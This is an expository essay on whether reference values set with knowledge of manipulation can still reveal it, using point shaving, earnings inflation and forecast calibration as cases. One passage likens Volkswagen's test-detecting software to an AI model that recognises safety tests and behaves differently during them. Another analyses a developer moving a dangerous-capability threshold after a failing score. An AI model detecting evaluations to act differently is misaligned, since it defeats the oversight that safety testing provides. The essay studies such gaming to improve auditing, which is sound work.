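# Can a metric set with knowledge of manipulation still reveal it?

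## Metrics set with knowledge of the behaviour they monitor

Auditors, regulators and economists often look for hidden misconduct by comparing actual results with the results that honest behaviour would produce. Economists call this forensic economics. Its subjects include teachers who cheat on exams, road builders who skimp on materials and surgeons who perform unnecessary heart operations (Zitzewitz, 2012, *Forensic Economics*). Somebody has to set the expected value for each comparison. If that person already knows about the misconduct and allows for it, the results may match the expected value while the misconduct continues.

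Suppose that, on past form, a strong college basketball team should beat a weak one by 14 points. Bettors suspect that gamblers have paid players on a few such favourites to win by less than they could. Bookmakers take this suspicion into account and quote a margin of 13.5 points instead. Over many such games, the favourites then beat the quoted margin about half the time, just as they would if every player were honest and the quoted margin were 14. Anyone who checks only how often favourites beat the quoted margin will therefore miss the manipulation.

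### How a point spread works

The quoted margin is the point spread, the margin by which bookmakers and bettors together expect the favourite to win. At a spread of 13.5, a bet on the favourite pays if the team wins by 14 or more, which is called "covering" the spread. A bet on the underdog pays if the underdog loses by 13 or fewer, or wins. When the spread is a whole number and the game ends exactly on it, the bookmaker refunds all bets. *How Do Markets Function?* (Levitt, 2002) explains that a bettor typically loses 110 units on a losing bet and gains 100 on a winning one, whichever team he picks. The difference is the bookmaker's commission, so a bettor has to win 52.4 percent of his bets to make a profit.

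Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004) note in *Prediction Markets* that an even-money bet on a spread is fair only if it is as likely to win as to lose, so the spread gives the market's estimate of the median margin, which need not equal the average. If the spread *s* is the median of the favourite's winning margin *M*, the favourite covers the spread with probability one half.

Anything people know before the game can shift that median. In principle, the spread accounts for every such factor, including team strength, injuries and venue, according to *Building an NCAA mens basketball predictive model and quantifying its success* (2014). A known tendency of some favourites to hold back is another such factor.

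Some invented numbers show how the adjustment works. Take 1,000 games in which the favourite, playing honestly, would win by 14 on average, and let the honest margins follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. In 38 of the games, players on the favourite make sure that it does not cover. At a spread of 14, half of the 962 honest favourites cover and none of the 38 crooked ones do, which gives 481 covers, or 48.1 percent. At a spread of 13.5 the honest favourites have a slightly easier task. About 52 percent of them cover, and 52 percent of 962 is 500. More generally, if a share *q* of favourites hold back and never cover, the bet is even when

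(1 − *q*) × P(honest margin > *s*) = 1/2.

The bookmaker only needs to know roughly how many games are crooked, not which 38 they are. The extra covers among honest favourites then make up for the missing covers in the crooked games.

A real cover rate close to one half is therefore consistent both with no fixing and with fixing by some players that bookmakers have priced in. Jonathan Gibbs, an economist at Stanford University, counted 7,822 wins against the spread for underdogs and 7,805 for favourites over 14 seasons of the National Basketball Association (NBA), according to The New York Sun's *Blowouts Likely Target Of Point-Shaving*. The market looked efficient, and warning signs appeared only when he divided the games by the size of the spread.

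A move from 14 to 13.5 does not look suspicious in itself either. Levitt reports that in professional football the spread changes 1.4 times on average in the five days before a game, and that 85 percent of the changes are of half a point, the smallest possible step. A player's sore ankle could explain a change of that size. Larger moves do attract attention. In March 2024 the monitoring company U.S. Integrity alerted casinos to unusual betting on a college game between Temple and the University of Alabama at Birmingham (UAB). Sports Illustrated's *Gambling Watchdog Alerts Unusual Wagering Activity on Temple Men’s Basketball Game* (2024) reported that at one casino UAB went from a 1.5-point favourite at the start of the day to an eight-point favourite by mid-afternoon. Such an alert is a reason to investigate, but it does not establish that anyone fixed the game.

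Even in an honest sport, favourites may not cover the spread exactly half the time. Levitt studied about 20,000 wagers by 285 entrants in an online football contest and found that they preferred favourites; in almost half of the games, at least two-thirds of the bets were on one side. He concluded that bookmakers exploit this preference by setting spreads a little too high, so that favourites cover slightly less than half the time. Bookmakers keep the underdogs' share of wins below 52.4 percent, the point at which a bettor could profit by always backing them. On this account, favourites in an entirely honest sport could cover between 47.6 and 50 percent of the time, a range that includes the 48.1 percent in the invented example. Bookmakers may not always do this. Dmochowski (2026), in *The profit-bias identity in sports betting*, examined 1,139 Major League Baseball games and also found that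 the public leaned heavily towards favourites, but he detected no matching distortion in the bookmakers' prices.

If bookmakers in the example had left the spread at 14, underdogs would have covered 51.9 percent of the time, too little for bettors to profit after the commission. Bettors who knew only the general rate of fixing could not have made money from it, so they would have had no strong reason to force the spread down. Markets can be partly informed, and an outside auditor will seldom know how far the spread was adjusted.

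### Reference values, residuals and power

*Manipulation* is a deliberate, hidden act that makes an outcome or a reported score misrepresent what people take it to show. A coach who rests his best players late in a game he has already won may keep his team from covering the point spread, but this isn't manipulation, because he does it openly and in order to win.

A *reference value* is the value with which someone compares an outcome, either an expected value, such as a point spread, or a permitted one, such as an emissions limit. It is *informed* if the person who set it knows how common the manipulation is or in which cases it occurs. The bookmaker who takes half a point off every spread knows only how common the manipulation is. A bookmaker who had heard that a particular team would hold back tonight could cut that team's spread sharply and leave the others alone.

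The *residual* is the outcome minus the reference value. If the favourite wins by 9 at a spread of 13.5, the residual is −4.5. An *outcome statistic* is any figure computed from results alone, such as the average residual, the share of favourites that cover or the share of cars that pass a test. Different statistics from the same games can support different conclusions. According to *Failing to Cover*, heavy favourites in basketball are no less likely to cover on average, yet the distribution of results has two peaks, one on each side of the result that honest play should make most common.

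A *threshold* is the score at which a rule, a safeguard or a penalty applies. It is a reference value with consequences, so people have a reason to care which side of it they fall on.

*Power* is the probability that a test detects manipulation when there is some. In the example, a statistician might take one half as the honest cover rate and accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. With 1,000 games, she would raise the alarm if the cover rate differed from one half by more than 3.1 percentage points. At the uninformed spread of 14, fixing lowers the rate by 1.9 points, and her test has a power of just over 20 percent. With 10,000 games, the margin shrinks to one point and the power rises to about 97 percent. At the informed spread of 13.5, the expected cover rate is one half even with fixing, so her test raises the alarm 5 percent of the time, as often as it would if nobody had fixed a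 game. No number of games would improve the test at this spread as long as she looks only at the cover rate.

Gregory (2017), in *Do Basketball Scoring Patterns Reflect Illegal Point Shaving or Optimal In-Game Adjustments?*, points out that an indirect test for corruption is valid only if honest people, responding to ordinary incentives, would not produce the pattern it looks for. In basketball, the economist Justin Wolfers read the results of strong favourites as a sign of widespread fixing, while Gregory, and Bernhardt and Heston (2010), in *Point Shaving in College Basketball*, attributed them to teams' efforts to win.

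### Who has the knowledge, and what they do with it

The phrase "a metric that takes manipulation into account" can describe at least three situations, and they call for different remedies.

In the betting example, the bookmaker allows for the manipulation when he sets the spread. This moves the reference value but doesn't change the results of the games. He has no part in the fixing and stands to lose money if he ignores it, so he has every reason to set the spread accurately. The adjustment improves his forecast, but it also removes the gap between forecast and result that an outside analyst would have used as evidence. The bookmaker still knows about the manipulation, though, and an investigator could ask him what he took off the spread and why.

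A threshold is less informative when the measured party sets it. An AI developer might commit to adding safeguards once a model scores 60 on a test of a dangerous capability, such as carrying out cyberattacks. The model scores 62, and the developer moves the threshold to 70. The score may be accurate, but the fact that the model is below the new threshold carries almost no information, because a developer who chooses the threshold after seeing the score can always set it higher. Unlike a bookmaker, the developer does not lose money by setting too lenient a threshold, and may well save money.

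Such a revision can be legitimate. The old test may have turned out to be too easy or to measure the wrong thing, and the developer may announce the change and explain it. It becomes manipulation if the developer conceals that the score prompted the change and lets others believe the result passed a rule fixed beforehand. To tell these cases apart, an outsider needs the earlier threshold, the score and the dates of both, not just a list of passes.

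The measured party may also know the test and adapt to it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected the official laboratory test and reduced emissions while it lasted; on the road the same cars emitted far more. The software changed the measured emissions, while the reference value, the legal limit, had not been adjusted to allow for cheating. Each laboratory reading was accurate, and a table of them would look much like one from clean cars, so reanalysing it could hardly have exposed the software. An independent measurement could have done so, meaning a second measurement of the same thing that the measured party can neither control nor anticipate. An AI model that detects a safety test and behaves differently during it poses the same difficulty.

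These situations occur together in basketball. Gregory describes point shaving, the usual name for this kind of fixing, as a player betting against his own favoured team and then managing his effort so that it wins by less than the spread. The player knows this reference value, so if bookmakers lower it from 13.5 to 12.5, he only has to aim for a winning margin of 12 instead of 13. An informed spread improves the market's forecast but does not make fixing much harder.

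Underdogs can also shave points, by losing more heavily than they otherwise would. Field Level Media's *Vegas bettor pleads guilty to game-fixing, point-shaving schemes* (2026) reports that a Las Vegas bettor pleaded guilty in October 2026 to bribery in sporting contests and other charges. Prosecutors said that players in American college basketball and the Chinese league took bribes in the scheme to help ensure that their teams failed to cover. The Independent's *Key facts in the latest NCAA basketball betting investigation* describes one of the allegedly fixed games, from March 2023, in which a player in China scored roughly 21 points below his average, his team lost by 31, and the favoured opponent covered. Point shaving by underdogs adds covers to the favourites' record, while point shaving by favourites removes them. If the two were equally common, the pooled cover rate could stay at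 one half even if the bookmaker suspected nothing.

### A narrower question than Goodhart's

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds in its popular form that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. For example, a school that is judged on its test scores may drill its pupils for the test, which makes the scores a poorer guide to what the pupils know.

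Goodhart's law concerns whether a metric still measures quality. Whether the metric still carries evidence of manipulation is a narrower question, and the answers can differ. The spread of 13.5 is a better forecast than the spread of 14, which makes it worse at revealing manipulation. By contrast, when a teacher falsifies exams, the marks no longer measure learning, but the pattern of answers may still reveal the cheating.

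An investigator may face a reference value set with knowledge of the behaviour it monitors, a threshold that can be moved or a test that can be recognised. She therefore needs to establish what outcome statistics can still show, and under which assumptions about honest behaviour. She also needs to establish what other evidence is required, whether that is the forecaster's own reasoning, a dated record of earlier thresholds or a measurement that the measured party did not expect.

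## What remains detectable when the reference value already allows for manipulation

If a bookmaker takes half a point off every spread to allow for manipulation, favourites again cover half the time. Something similar happens whenever a well-informed person sets a reference value as a forecast, as a short proof shows. The result depends on what that person knew at the time, so an investigator with different information can still find the manipulation.

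### Why the residuals average zero

Suppose a bookmaker sets the reference value *v* at the winning margin he expects on average, given all the information *I* that he has:

*v* = E(*M* | *I*).

Here *M* is the favourite's actual margin, and E(*M* | *I*) is its average over all games that look the same to him. (A real point spread is closer to the median margin, but averages make the algebra simpler and the difference turns out to be tiny.)

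Now take any group of games that he could have picked out in advance, such as home games, games in March or games involving a team he distrusts. The group consists of smaller sets of games that look the same to him, and in each set he has chosen *v* to equal the average margin. The residuals in each set therefore average zero, and so do the residuals in the whole group *G*:

E(*M* − *v* | *G*) = 0 for every group *G* that can be defined from *I*.

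The proof does not assume that anyone plays honestly. If the bookmaker knows how often favourites hold back, his forecast already includes the points they give away.

Economists know this as a property of rational expectations, which go back to Muth (1961), *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*. Muth also explained that markets should come close to rational expectations because anyone with a better forecast could profit from it until other people's expectations caught up. Mishkin (1983), *Are Market Forecasts Rational?*, states the condition that economists usually test: forecast errors should not correlate with anything in the forecaster's information. Samuelson's *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly* (1965, reprinted in 2015) derives a similar result for prices, that the next price change is uncorrelated with earlier ones.

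### A worked example

Let the favourite's margin be

*M* = μ − *mD* + noise,

where μ is the margin to expect from honest play and *D* is 1 in a fixed game and 0 in any other. A game is fixed with probability *p* = 0.06, fixing costs the favourite *m* = 8 points, and the noise follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 11 points.

The eight points are invented, but the other figures are not far from published ones. According to Gregory, Wolfers inferred the six percent share of strong favourites from a test of symmetry. *Is Point Shaving in College Basketball Widespread?* (Berkowitz, Depken and Gandar, 2016) examined 21,190 games from six seasons and found that margins varied around the spread with a standard deviation of 10.5 points, and 10.6 among the 4,561 favourites with a spread of 12 or more.

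A bookmaker who has never heard of point shaving sets the reference value at μ. The average residual is then −0.06 × 8 = −0.48 points. The residuals have a variance of 124.6, slightly more than 11² = 121, because fixed and honest games are mixed together. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the shortfall, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, an auditor needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 124.6 / 0.48² ≈ 4,200 games.

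On the normal curve, 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent risk and 0.84 to the 80 percent chance. Berkowitz and colleagues' data contain about 760 strong favourites a season, so she would have to wait between five and six seasons.

A bookmaker who knows the rate of fixing sets the reference value at μ − 0.48 instead. The average residual is then zero, and the auditor can learn no more from it with 4 million games than with 4,200. If players fixed 30 percent of games and the bookmaker knew it, he would subtract 2.4 points from μ and the residuals would again average zero. Favourites cover 50.1 percent of the time because he has matched the average and not the median, but the auditor would need around 1.4 million games to notice.

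He might even know which games are fixed and take eight points off the spread only for those. The residuals would then average zero within the fixed games too, so even if every player confessed and the auditor looked up each fixed game, he would find that the team had, on average, done as well as the spread predicted. But the spreads for those games would look odd, because each would be eight points lower than the teams' records suggest.

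Most setters have partial knowledge of the manipulation. If players fix 6 percent of games and the bookmaker believes they fix a share *b*, the average residual is −8 × (0.06 − *b*). A bookmaker who guesses 4 percent leaves a shortfall of 0.16 points, which takes about 38,000 games to detect. One who guesses 10 percent subtracts too much, and favourites then beat the reference value by 0.32 points on average. A test of averages therefore measures the setter's error in estimating the manipulation, and that error can be zero even when the manipulation is large.

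Average residuals can be misleading. In the games that Berkowitz and colleagues studied, the strong favourites, which Wolfers had suspected, missed the spread by an average of 0.01 points, a difference that chance easily explains. Weaker favourites fell short by an average of 0.40 points, too much to attribute to chance. Berkowitz and colleagues also found some evidence that bookmakers shade spreads towards favourites. An auditor who relied on averages would have investigated the weaker favourites instead of the teams Wolfers suspected.

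Perfectly informed forecasts are an ideal case. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* notes that a vast literature has rejected the prediction that forecast errors average zero for people's stated expectations of inflation and other variables. Mishkin points out that markets can do better than their individual members because a few well-informed traders are enough to remove the profit opportunities. He found little evidence of irrational interest-rate forecasts in bond prices between 1954 and 1976, although he rejected the rationality of inflation forecasts for 1959 to 1969.

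A setter can also allow for manipulation without knowing about it. Suppose an analyst fits a statistical model to past margins, and players fixed 6 percent of those games. The model's predictions will be about half a point lower than honest play would justify, and its residuals will average zero. She may take this as a sign that the games are clean, but the residuals average zero because the predictions already include the average effect of the fixing. An average of zero also doesn't prove that the setter knows anything, since forecasters with no knowledge can pass some tests of calibration.

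### What an auditor can still use

Subtracting a constant from every reference value shifts the distribution of residuals without changing its shape. In the example, 94 percent of the residuals centre on +0.48 and 6 percent on −7.52, which gives the distribution a slightly longer left tail. The usual measure of skewness, which is zero for a symmetrical distribution, is −0.018. Detecting a skew this small takes about 141,000 games, or 185 seasons of games with strong favourites.

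Rare but drastic fixing is easier to detect with a test of skewness, because skewness grows roughly with the cube of the points lost. If players fixed only 3 percent of games but gave away 16 points each time, the average shortfall would still be 0.48 points, but the test would need only about 8,000 games to detect it.

Fixing also widens the distribution, from a standard deviation of 11 points to 11.16. If the auditor knew that honest play produces exactly 11, about 18,000 games would be enough to detect this, but she will rarely know it that precisely. In Berkowitz and colleagues' data, the standard deviation is 10.48 for weaker favourites and 10.65 for strong ones, a difference as large as the one she is looking for.

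Skewness has the same weakness. The residuals for real strong favourites have a skewness of 0.161, nearly nine times as large as in the example and in the opposite direction. Gregory shows that teams that only want to win can skew the margins either way, depending on whether stalling when ahead hurts them more than hurrying when behind does. Fixers can also skew the margins either way. Players who give away points in every fixed game lengthen the left tail, while players who only trim comfortable wins add to the right skew. An auditor who relies on the shape of the distribution therefore has to know both what honest results look like and how the fixers operate.

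Tests that use outside records are far more powerful. Suppose that bank transfers or phone messages, which the bookmaker never saw, identify the fixed games. Against the informed reference value, these games have an average residual of −7.52 points. About 17 of them, the number expected among roughly 280 games, are enough for a test with 80 percent power. Less reliable records can still help. If a share *q* of the games on a list are fixed, the list's average residual is −8 × (*q* − 0.06). If half the games on an informant's list are fixed, the auditor needs about 87 listed games. If the list contains only twice the usual share of fixed games, she needs about 4,400, and if the informant picks games at random, the list doesn't help her.

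For manipulation to remain detectable, the bookmaker must have lacked the information when he set the spread, as is the case with bets placed during a match. *Integrity at Stake* (2026) uses live betting data from Italy's second football division, in the seasons 2018/19 to 2020/21, to predict how much money people would normally bet on a match given its characteristics, then looks for outliers. Like the alert about the Temple game, an outlier is only a reason to investigate. The predicted volume is also a reference value, so if suspicious betting were common in the data used to fit the model, some of it would look normal.

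A second betting market may not provide independent evidence. Berkowitz and colleagues used money lines, which are odds on which team wins regardless of the margin, to calculate how often strong favourites should win without covering the spread. They reasoned that if betting odds already reflected these narrow wins, widespread point shaving was not a credible explanation. But bookmakers who knew about the fixing would have expected the narrow wins too. If half of all strong favourites fail to cover an informed spread, and the money line correctly implies that 8 percent lose outright, then 42 percent must win without covering, whether or not anyone is cheating. The comparison can therefore show that bookmakers were surprised, but agreement between the two markets cannot rule out point shaving.

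An auditor can still detect manipulation if the incentive to manipulate varies and whoever set the reference value ignored that variation. Suppose players fix 12 percent of the games in one half of the schedule, where gamblers can place large bets, and none in the other half. The bookmaker knows only the overall rate of 6 percent and takes 0.48 points off every spread. On average, favourites then fall short of the spread by 0.48 points in the first half of the schedule and exceed it by 0.48 in the second. The auditor can detect this difference with about 2,100 games from each half, which is no more in total than she would have needed if the bookmaker had been unaware of the fixing. She would find no difference if he had adjusted the spreads in each half for that half's rate of fixing.

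People who set a reference value often do not know who has a reason to cheat. *Sequential Reporting Bias* models managers who report their companies' results to investors who are unsure of the managers' objectives. In the model, this uncertainty prevents a report from fully revealing what the manager knows. The investors can adjust for the typical manager but not for each individual one.

The comparison also requires honest people to behave alike in both groups, which is harder to guarantee. Diemer and Leeds (2010), in *Point Shaving in NCAA Basketball*, found that the statistical signs of point shaving grew with the incentive to shave and that it was not a significant factor in post-season games, where the incentive is weaker. That fits with corruption, but an honest team may also play differently when a loss would end its season. Bernhardt and Heston found evidence for an innocent explanation,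 since patterns were similar in games with and without a betting line, and nobody could profit from beating the spread in games without one.

The timing of changes in the reference value can reveal manipulation that the final value already allows for. Suppose a bookmaker opens the spread at 14 points, hears in the afternoon that players have taken a bribe, and closes it at 6. The residuals in such games average zero when measured from the closing spread but −8 when measured from the opening spread, so an auditor who kept the opening spreads would need only about 15 such games to detect the difference. However, an injury to the best player would also lower the spread, and the team would do as badly as the new spread predicts. To distinguish the two cases, the auditor needs dated values and a separate account of the news that arrived between them.

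Bernhardt and Heston used line movements to separate innocent from criminal explanations. Berkowitz and colleagues, reviewing this and related work, report that the movements away from favourites that widespread fixing would cause appear to be absent. This is evidence against bettors learning of last-minute tips. It is weaker evidence against a general rate of fixing that bookmakers had allowed for from the start, because a spread that already opened half a point lower would not need to move.

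### Thresholds chosen after the score

When a developer sets his own threshold, a likelihood ratio measures how much a pass should change the estimated odds of a hazard. The ratio is the probability of a pass if the hazard is present, divided by the probability of a pass if it is absent. By Bayes' rule, the odds after a pass are the prior odds times this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

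Suppose an AI model is tested for a dangerous capability and passes if it scores below a threshold. Hazardous models score 70 on average and safe ones 50, each with a standard deviation of 10. Before the test, an auditor thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the model is hazardous.

If the developer fixes the threshold at 60 in advance, 84 percent of safe models and 16 percent of hazardous models pass. The likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.16/0.84, or about 0.19, which lowers the auditor's estimate of the probability that the model is hazardous from 20 percent to 4.5 percent.

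If instead he waits for the score and picks a threshold just above it, every model passes. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the auditor's estimate of the chance of a hazard should stay at 20 percent. She does not need to decide whether he acted in bad faith, because the calculation depends only on what he would have done with a different score.

| What the auditor learns | Probability if hazardous | Probability if safe | Chance of a hazard afterwards |
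|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, threshold fixed at 60 beforehand | 16% | 84% | 4.5% |
| Pass, developer willing to raise the threshold to 70 but no further | 50% | 98% | 11% |
| Pass, developer raises the threshold after half of all failures | 58% | 92% | 14% |
| Pass, developer always raises the threshold above the score | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Developer raised the threshold, which he does only after a failure | 84% | 16% | 57% |

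A developer who will raise his threshold to 70 but no further has in effect fixed it at 70, so a pass still carries some information. The auditor can infer this only if she knows his limit, and a developer who has already moved a threshold may struggle to convince her that he has a limit.

The last row shows how likely a hazard can be even when a model passes. If he moves the threshold only when a model has failed, she can infer from the move that it failed, and the chance of a hazard rises to 57 percent. If he would also have revised the threshold for a tenth of the models that had passed, for good technical reasons, the chance falls to 47 percent, still more than twice her initial estimate.

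The score is also informative, because a hazardous model is about one and a half times as likely as a safe one to score 62. Publishing the score would raise her estimate to 27 percent.

### Accurate share prices and inflated earnings

In company accounts, manipulation can persist even when everyone correctly allows for it. Stein's *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989) models managers who care about today's share price as well as long-run earnings. In the model, managers inflate earnings even though investors are not fooled. Many economists had argued that such managers had no reason to do this, since investors would not be fooled for long.

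In his model, a firm's natural earnings are what it would report without manipulation. They have a lasting part, which drifts over the years, and a passing part, which affects only one year. The manager can secretly add an amount *b* to this year's earnings by borrowing from next year's. He might, for instance, give clients less attention or set prices so high that the firm slowly loses customers. Next year's earnings then fall by *c*(*b*), and each additional dollar he borrows reduces them by more than the one before.

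Investors cannot see *b*, but they understand the manager's incentives and can work out what he will do. In equilibrium he borrows the same amount every year, up to the point where

*c*′(*b*) = [(1 + *r*)/(1 − π)] × [1 + πα/*r*].

The left side is next year's cost of the last dollar he moves into this year. On the right, *r* is the discount rate, π is the fraction of his shares he will sell at today's price, and α is the weight investors give to current earnings when they forecast future ones. If he plans to sell no shares, π = 0 and the condition becomes *c*′(*b*) = 1 + *r*, so he borrows nothing. He borrows more when π or α is higher.

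Suppose the discount rate is 10 percent, the manager will sell 3 percent of his shares, and investors give current earnings a weight of one half. Under the formula, he borrows until the last dollar costs $1.30, whereas an undistorted manager would stop at $1.10. If borrowing costs *c*(*b*) = 1.1*b* + 0.02*b*², he borrows about 5 a year and pays back 6. With natural earnings of 100, he adds 5, loses 6 to last year's borrowing, and reports 99. Investors add back 1, conclude that natural earnings are 100, and value the firm correctly.

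If the manager stopped inflating earnings this year, he would report 94, because he still has to pay for last year's borrowing. Investors would expect him to have added 5 as usual, so they would infer natural earnings of 95. They would treat half of the apparent fall as lasting and lower their forecast for every future year by 2.5, which would reduce the firm's value by 25, or about 2.5 percent. Next year's earnings would be 6 higher, but he would be slightly worse off because he sells some of his shares now. Stein compares this to a prisoner's dilemma. Managers and investors would be better off if managers didn't inflate earnings and investors didn't allow for it, but if investors made no allowance, every manager would have a reason to start inflating.

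An accurate share price therefore does not show that a firm's accounts are honest. Investors' valuation errors average zero both when managers inflate earnings by an amount investors foresee and when managers inflate nothing and investors know it. Someone who checks prices against later results cannot tell the two situations apart, although in the first the firm gives up good investments every year.

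Every manager in Stein's model inflates by the same amount, so investors value each firm correctly. When only some managers cheat, investors may value firms correctly on average but misprice individual ones. In *Accounting Manipulation, Peer Pressure, and Internal Control*, a bad manager who manipulates successfully looks just like a good one, so investors discount the whole group enough to break even. The bad manager gets an inflated price at the good manager's expense. The bookmaker who knows only the rate of fixing makes the same kind of error, setting the spread 0.48 points too low for honest favourites and 7.52 points too high for crooked ones.

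Stein also argued that a rise in share prices when companies announce new investment does not show that managers are investing enough. The economist Michael Jensen had cited a finding of such rises and concluded that rational managers had no reason to underinvest. But managers who underinvest accept only projects with unusually high returns. With the numbers above, they would demand 30 percent where 10 percent would justify the investment, so any project they announce is especially good news. The more they underinvest, the more favourably investors should respond to each announcement. Underinvestment is also difficult to test for directly, because managers are least likely to cut what appears clearly in the accounts, such as spending on plant and equipment.

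A decision-maker who can commit in advance to how she will use data can reduce manipulation. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), data become less informative as decisions depend more strongly on them, so she gains accuracy by committing to give the data less weight than would seem best once they arrive. Stein's investors make no such commitment and weigh current earnings by how informative they are.

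More frequent or more precise measurement may not help reveal manipulation. *Learning from Manipulable Signals* (Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues, 2020) studies a principal, such as a venture capitalist, who watches a noisy measure of an agent's performance and decides when to end the relationship. The agent can secretly improve the measure at a cost. In this model, too much transparency can inhibit learning, and as both sides become extremely patient, the principal learns nothing useful from the measure. A spike in expected performance also often precedes the end of the relationship in the model, so an unusually good result may justify a closer look.

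Evidence of inflated earnings is most likely to appear when incentives change. Stein cites Analog Devices, a semiconductor manufacturer that set up a venture capital subsidiary in 1980. By the end of 1984 the subsidiary had invested over $28 million in more than a dozen ventures, whose running losses did not appear in Analog's income statement. In 1985 a change in accounting standards forced the company to include them. The subsidiary's investments fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986 and $6.1 million in 1987, while spending on in-house research kept growing briskly. The timing is consistent with the company protecting its reported earnings, but this is a single firm, and the ventures may have become less attractive. Stein called the case suggestive and wanted a broader study.

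Even managers who clearly cut investment to raise reported earnings may not intend to mislead. *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (2026) considers firms whose share price has just fallen, when investors cannot tell whether the bad news is temporary. Managers know more but cannot credibly say so. They can instead signal what they know with a costly investment cut that raises earnings. An auditor who sees only the cut and the higher earnings cannot distinguish this signal from the hidden borrowing in Stein's model. She would need to know what the managers knew at the time.

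## Tests that an uninformed or dishonest party can pass

A bookmaker who knows the rate of fixing can set spreads whose errors average zero. Someone who knows nothing about the games can also build a perfect record on some common tests if he knows which test the auditor will use. Mathematicians have studied this problem mainly in terms of weather forecasts.

### Calibration without knowledge

Nobody can prove a forecaster wrong the day after he announces a 70 percent chance of rain. Over many such days they can. A forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on about 70 percent of the days for which he said 70 percent, on about 30 percent of the days for which he said 30 percent, and so on for every number he uses. His calibration error is the average gap between forecast and frequency,

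*K* = Σ (*n*(*p*)/*T*) × |*r*(*p*) − *p*|,

where *T* is the number of days, *n*(*p*) is the number of days on which he forecast *p*, and *r*(*p*) is the share of those days on which it rained.

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, treat forecasting as a game against Nature, which can choose the weather that is worst for the forecaster. A forecaster who can randomise can bring his forecasts as close to the actual frequencies as he likes, whatever the weather, but Nature can prevent this if he cannot randomise. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, recalls that many journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper on the grounds that the result "cannot be true", and that it was published seven years after the technical report.

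An example shows why the forecaster has to randomise. Suppose it rains whenever he puts the chance of rain below 50 percent, and never otherwise. Each of his forecasts is then at least 50 points off. The weather can be set this way only if his forecast is known first, and drawing the forecast at random at the last moment prevents that.

*A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* (Foster, 1999) gives a rule that a forecaster could follow by hand. Suppose he gives the chance of rain only as 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent, and each forecast stands for a band 20 points wide, so that 30 percent means 20 to 40 percent. If there is a forecast he has never used, or one for which the frequency of rain has been within its band, he announces it. Otherwise he finds two neighbouring forecasts where it has rained too often for the lower and too rarely for the higher, and picks one of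 them at random. Such a pair must exist, because it can never have rained too rarely for the lowest forecast or too often for the highest.

Suppose he has said 30 percent on 20 days and it rained on 12 of them, 4 more than the top of the band allows. He has also said 50 percent on 20 other days and it rained on 6 of them, 2 fewer than the bottom of that band requires. Under the rule, he says 30 percent tomorrow with probability 1/3 and 50 percent with probability 2/3.

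If it rains, saying 30 percent raises the excess from 4 to 4.6, while saying 50 percent cuts the shortfall from 2 to 1.4. If it stays dry, saying 30 percent cuts the excess to 3.6, while saying 50 percent raises the shortfall to 2.4. The squares of the two errors add up to 20 today. With these probabilities, the expected total tomorrow is 20.36 if it rains and 20.16 if it stays dry, so on average neither outcome makes his record much worse.

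Under this rule, the expected total of squared errors never grows by more than 1 a day. After 10,000 days it is at most 10,000, and the typical error for any one forecast is at most 100 days, or 1 percent of all days, even though the forecaster has never looked at the sky. Hart uses a different method to prove a general bound, which is that over *N*³ days a forecaster can keep his expected calibration error to 1/*N* or less. So 1,000 days are enough to keep the expected error to 10 percentage points, and 8,000 days are enough to keep it to 5.

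Foster and Hart (2021) call this "backcasting" in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, because the forecaster only corrects his past record and predicts nothing. They suggest that good calibration should therefore not surprise anyone. For example, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight had given a 10 percent chance to 107,962 events, and 9 percent of them happened. Foster and Hart do not claim that such forecasters hedge on purpose, and a good record could equally come from real knowledge.

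The random draw protects the forecaster only if nobody can react to it. Players who shave points see the spread before the game and aim just below it, so they can do what Nature does in the example. Foster and Hart show that the forecaster can still pass if the auditor is slightly less strict and pools days with similar forecasts, instead of treating 69.9 and 70 percent as separate. He then needs no randomisation, and he passes even if everyone knows his forecast in advance.

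Calibration is still useful because it means people can take forecasts at face value. A traveller in an unfamiliar city can decide to carry an umbrella whenever the forecast exceeds 70 percent, without first studying the local forecaster's habits. But that is all calibration shows, and a forecaster can achieve it without knowing anything about tomorrow's weather.

### Scores that reward knowledge

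Suppose it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates between 100 and 0 percent and is always right, while another says 50 percent every day. Both are perfectly calibrated. Foster and Hart (2023) use this example to argue that calibration is the wrong test of expertise. The *Brier score*, where lower is better, averages the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none). It distinguishes the two forecasters, giving the first 0 and the second 0.25.

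The Brier score is the sum of a calibration score, this time with squared gaps, and a refinement score, which measures how well the forecaster sorts rainy days from dry ones. Foster and Hart point out in *Calibeating* that anyone can make the calibration part as small as he likes, so any evidence of expertise lies in the refinement part. The Brier score is also *proper*, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by announcing what he believes. If the chance of rain is 50% and he knows nothing more, randomising cannot bring his expected score below 0.25.

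However, an ignorant forecaster can score well by using an expert's forecasts to sort the days. Suppose the expert says 90 percent on half of all days, when it rains 70 percent of the time, and 10 percent on the other half, when it rains 20 percent of the time. His Brier score is 0.21, of which 0.025 is calibration and 0.185 is refinement. A copier reads the expert's forecast each morning and announces how often it has rained so far after that forecast. His forecasts will soon be close to 70 and 20 percent, and his score will approach 0.185. An auditor who compared only the scores would rank the copier above the expert, and she would need to know who published first to see her mistake.

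Such rankings can also depend on the scoring rule. Foster and Hart (2026) show in *Proper Calibeating* that a calibrated forecaster remains calibrated under every bounded proper scoring rule, but a forecaster who beats an expert under one such rule may not do so under another. They construct two perfectly calibrated forecasters, one of whom sorts as well as the other under the Brier score but less well under a different proper rule.

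The auditor also needs a pass mark to decide which scores are good enough, and the right mark depends on how predictable the weather is. If she passes only forecasters who score below 0.20, she will fail a true expert in a place where rain is as unpredictable as a coin toss. If she insists on never failing a true expert, she faces a much more general problem.

### Why a fair test on finite data can be passed

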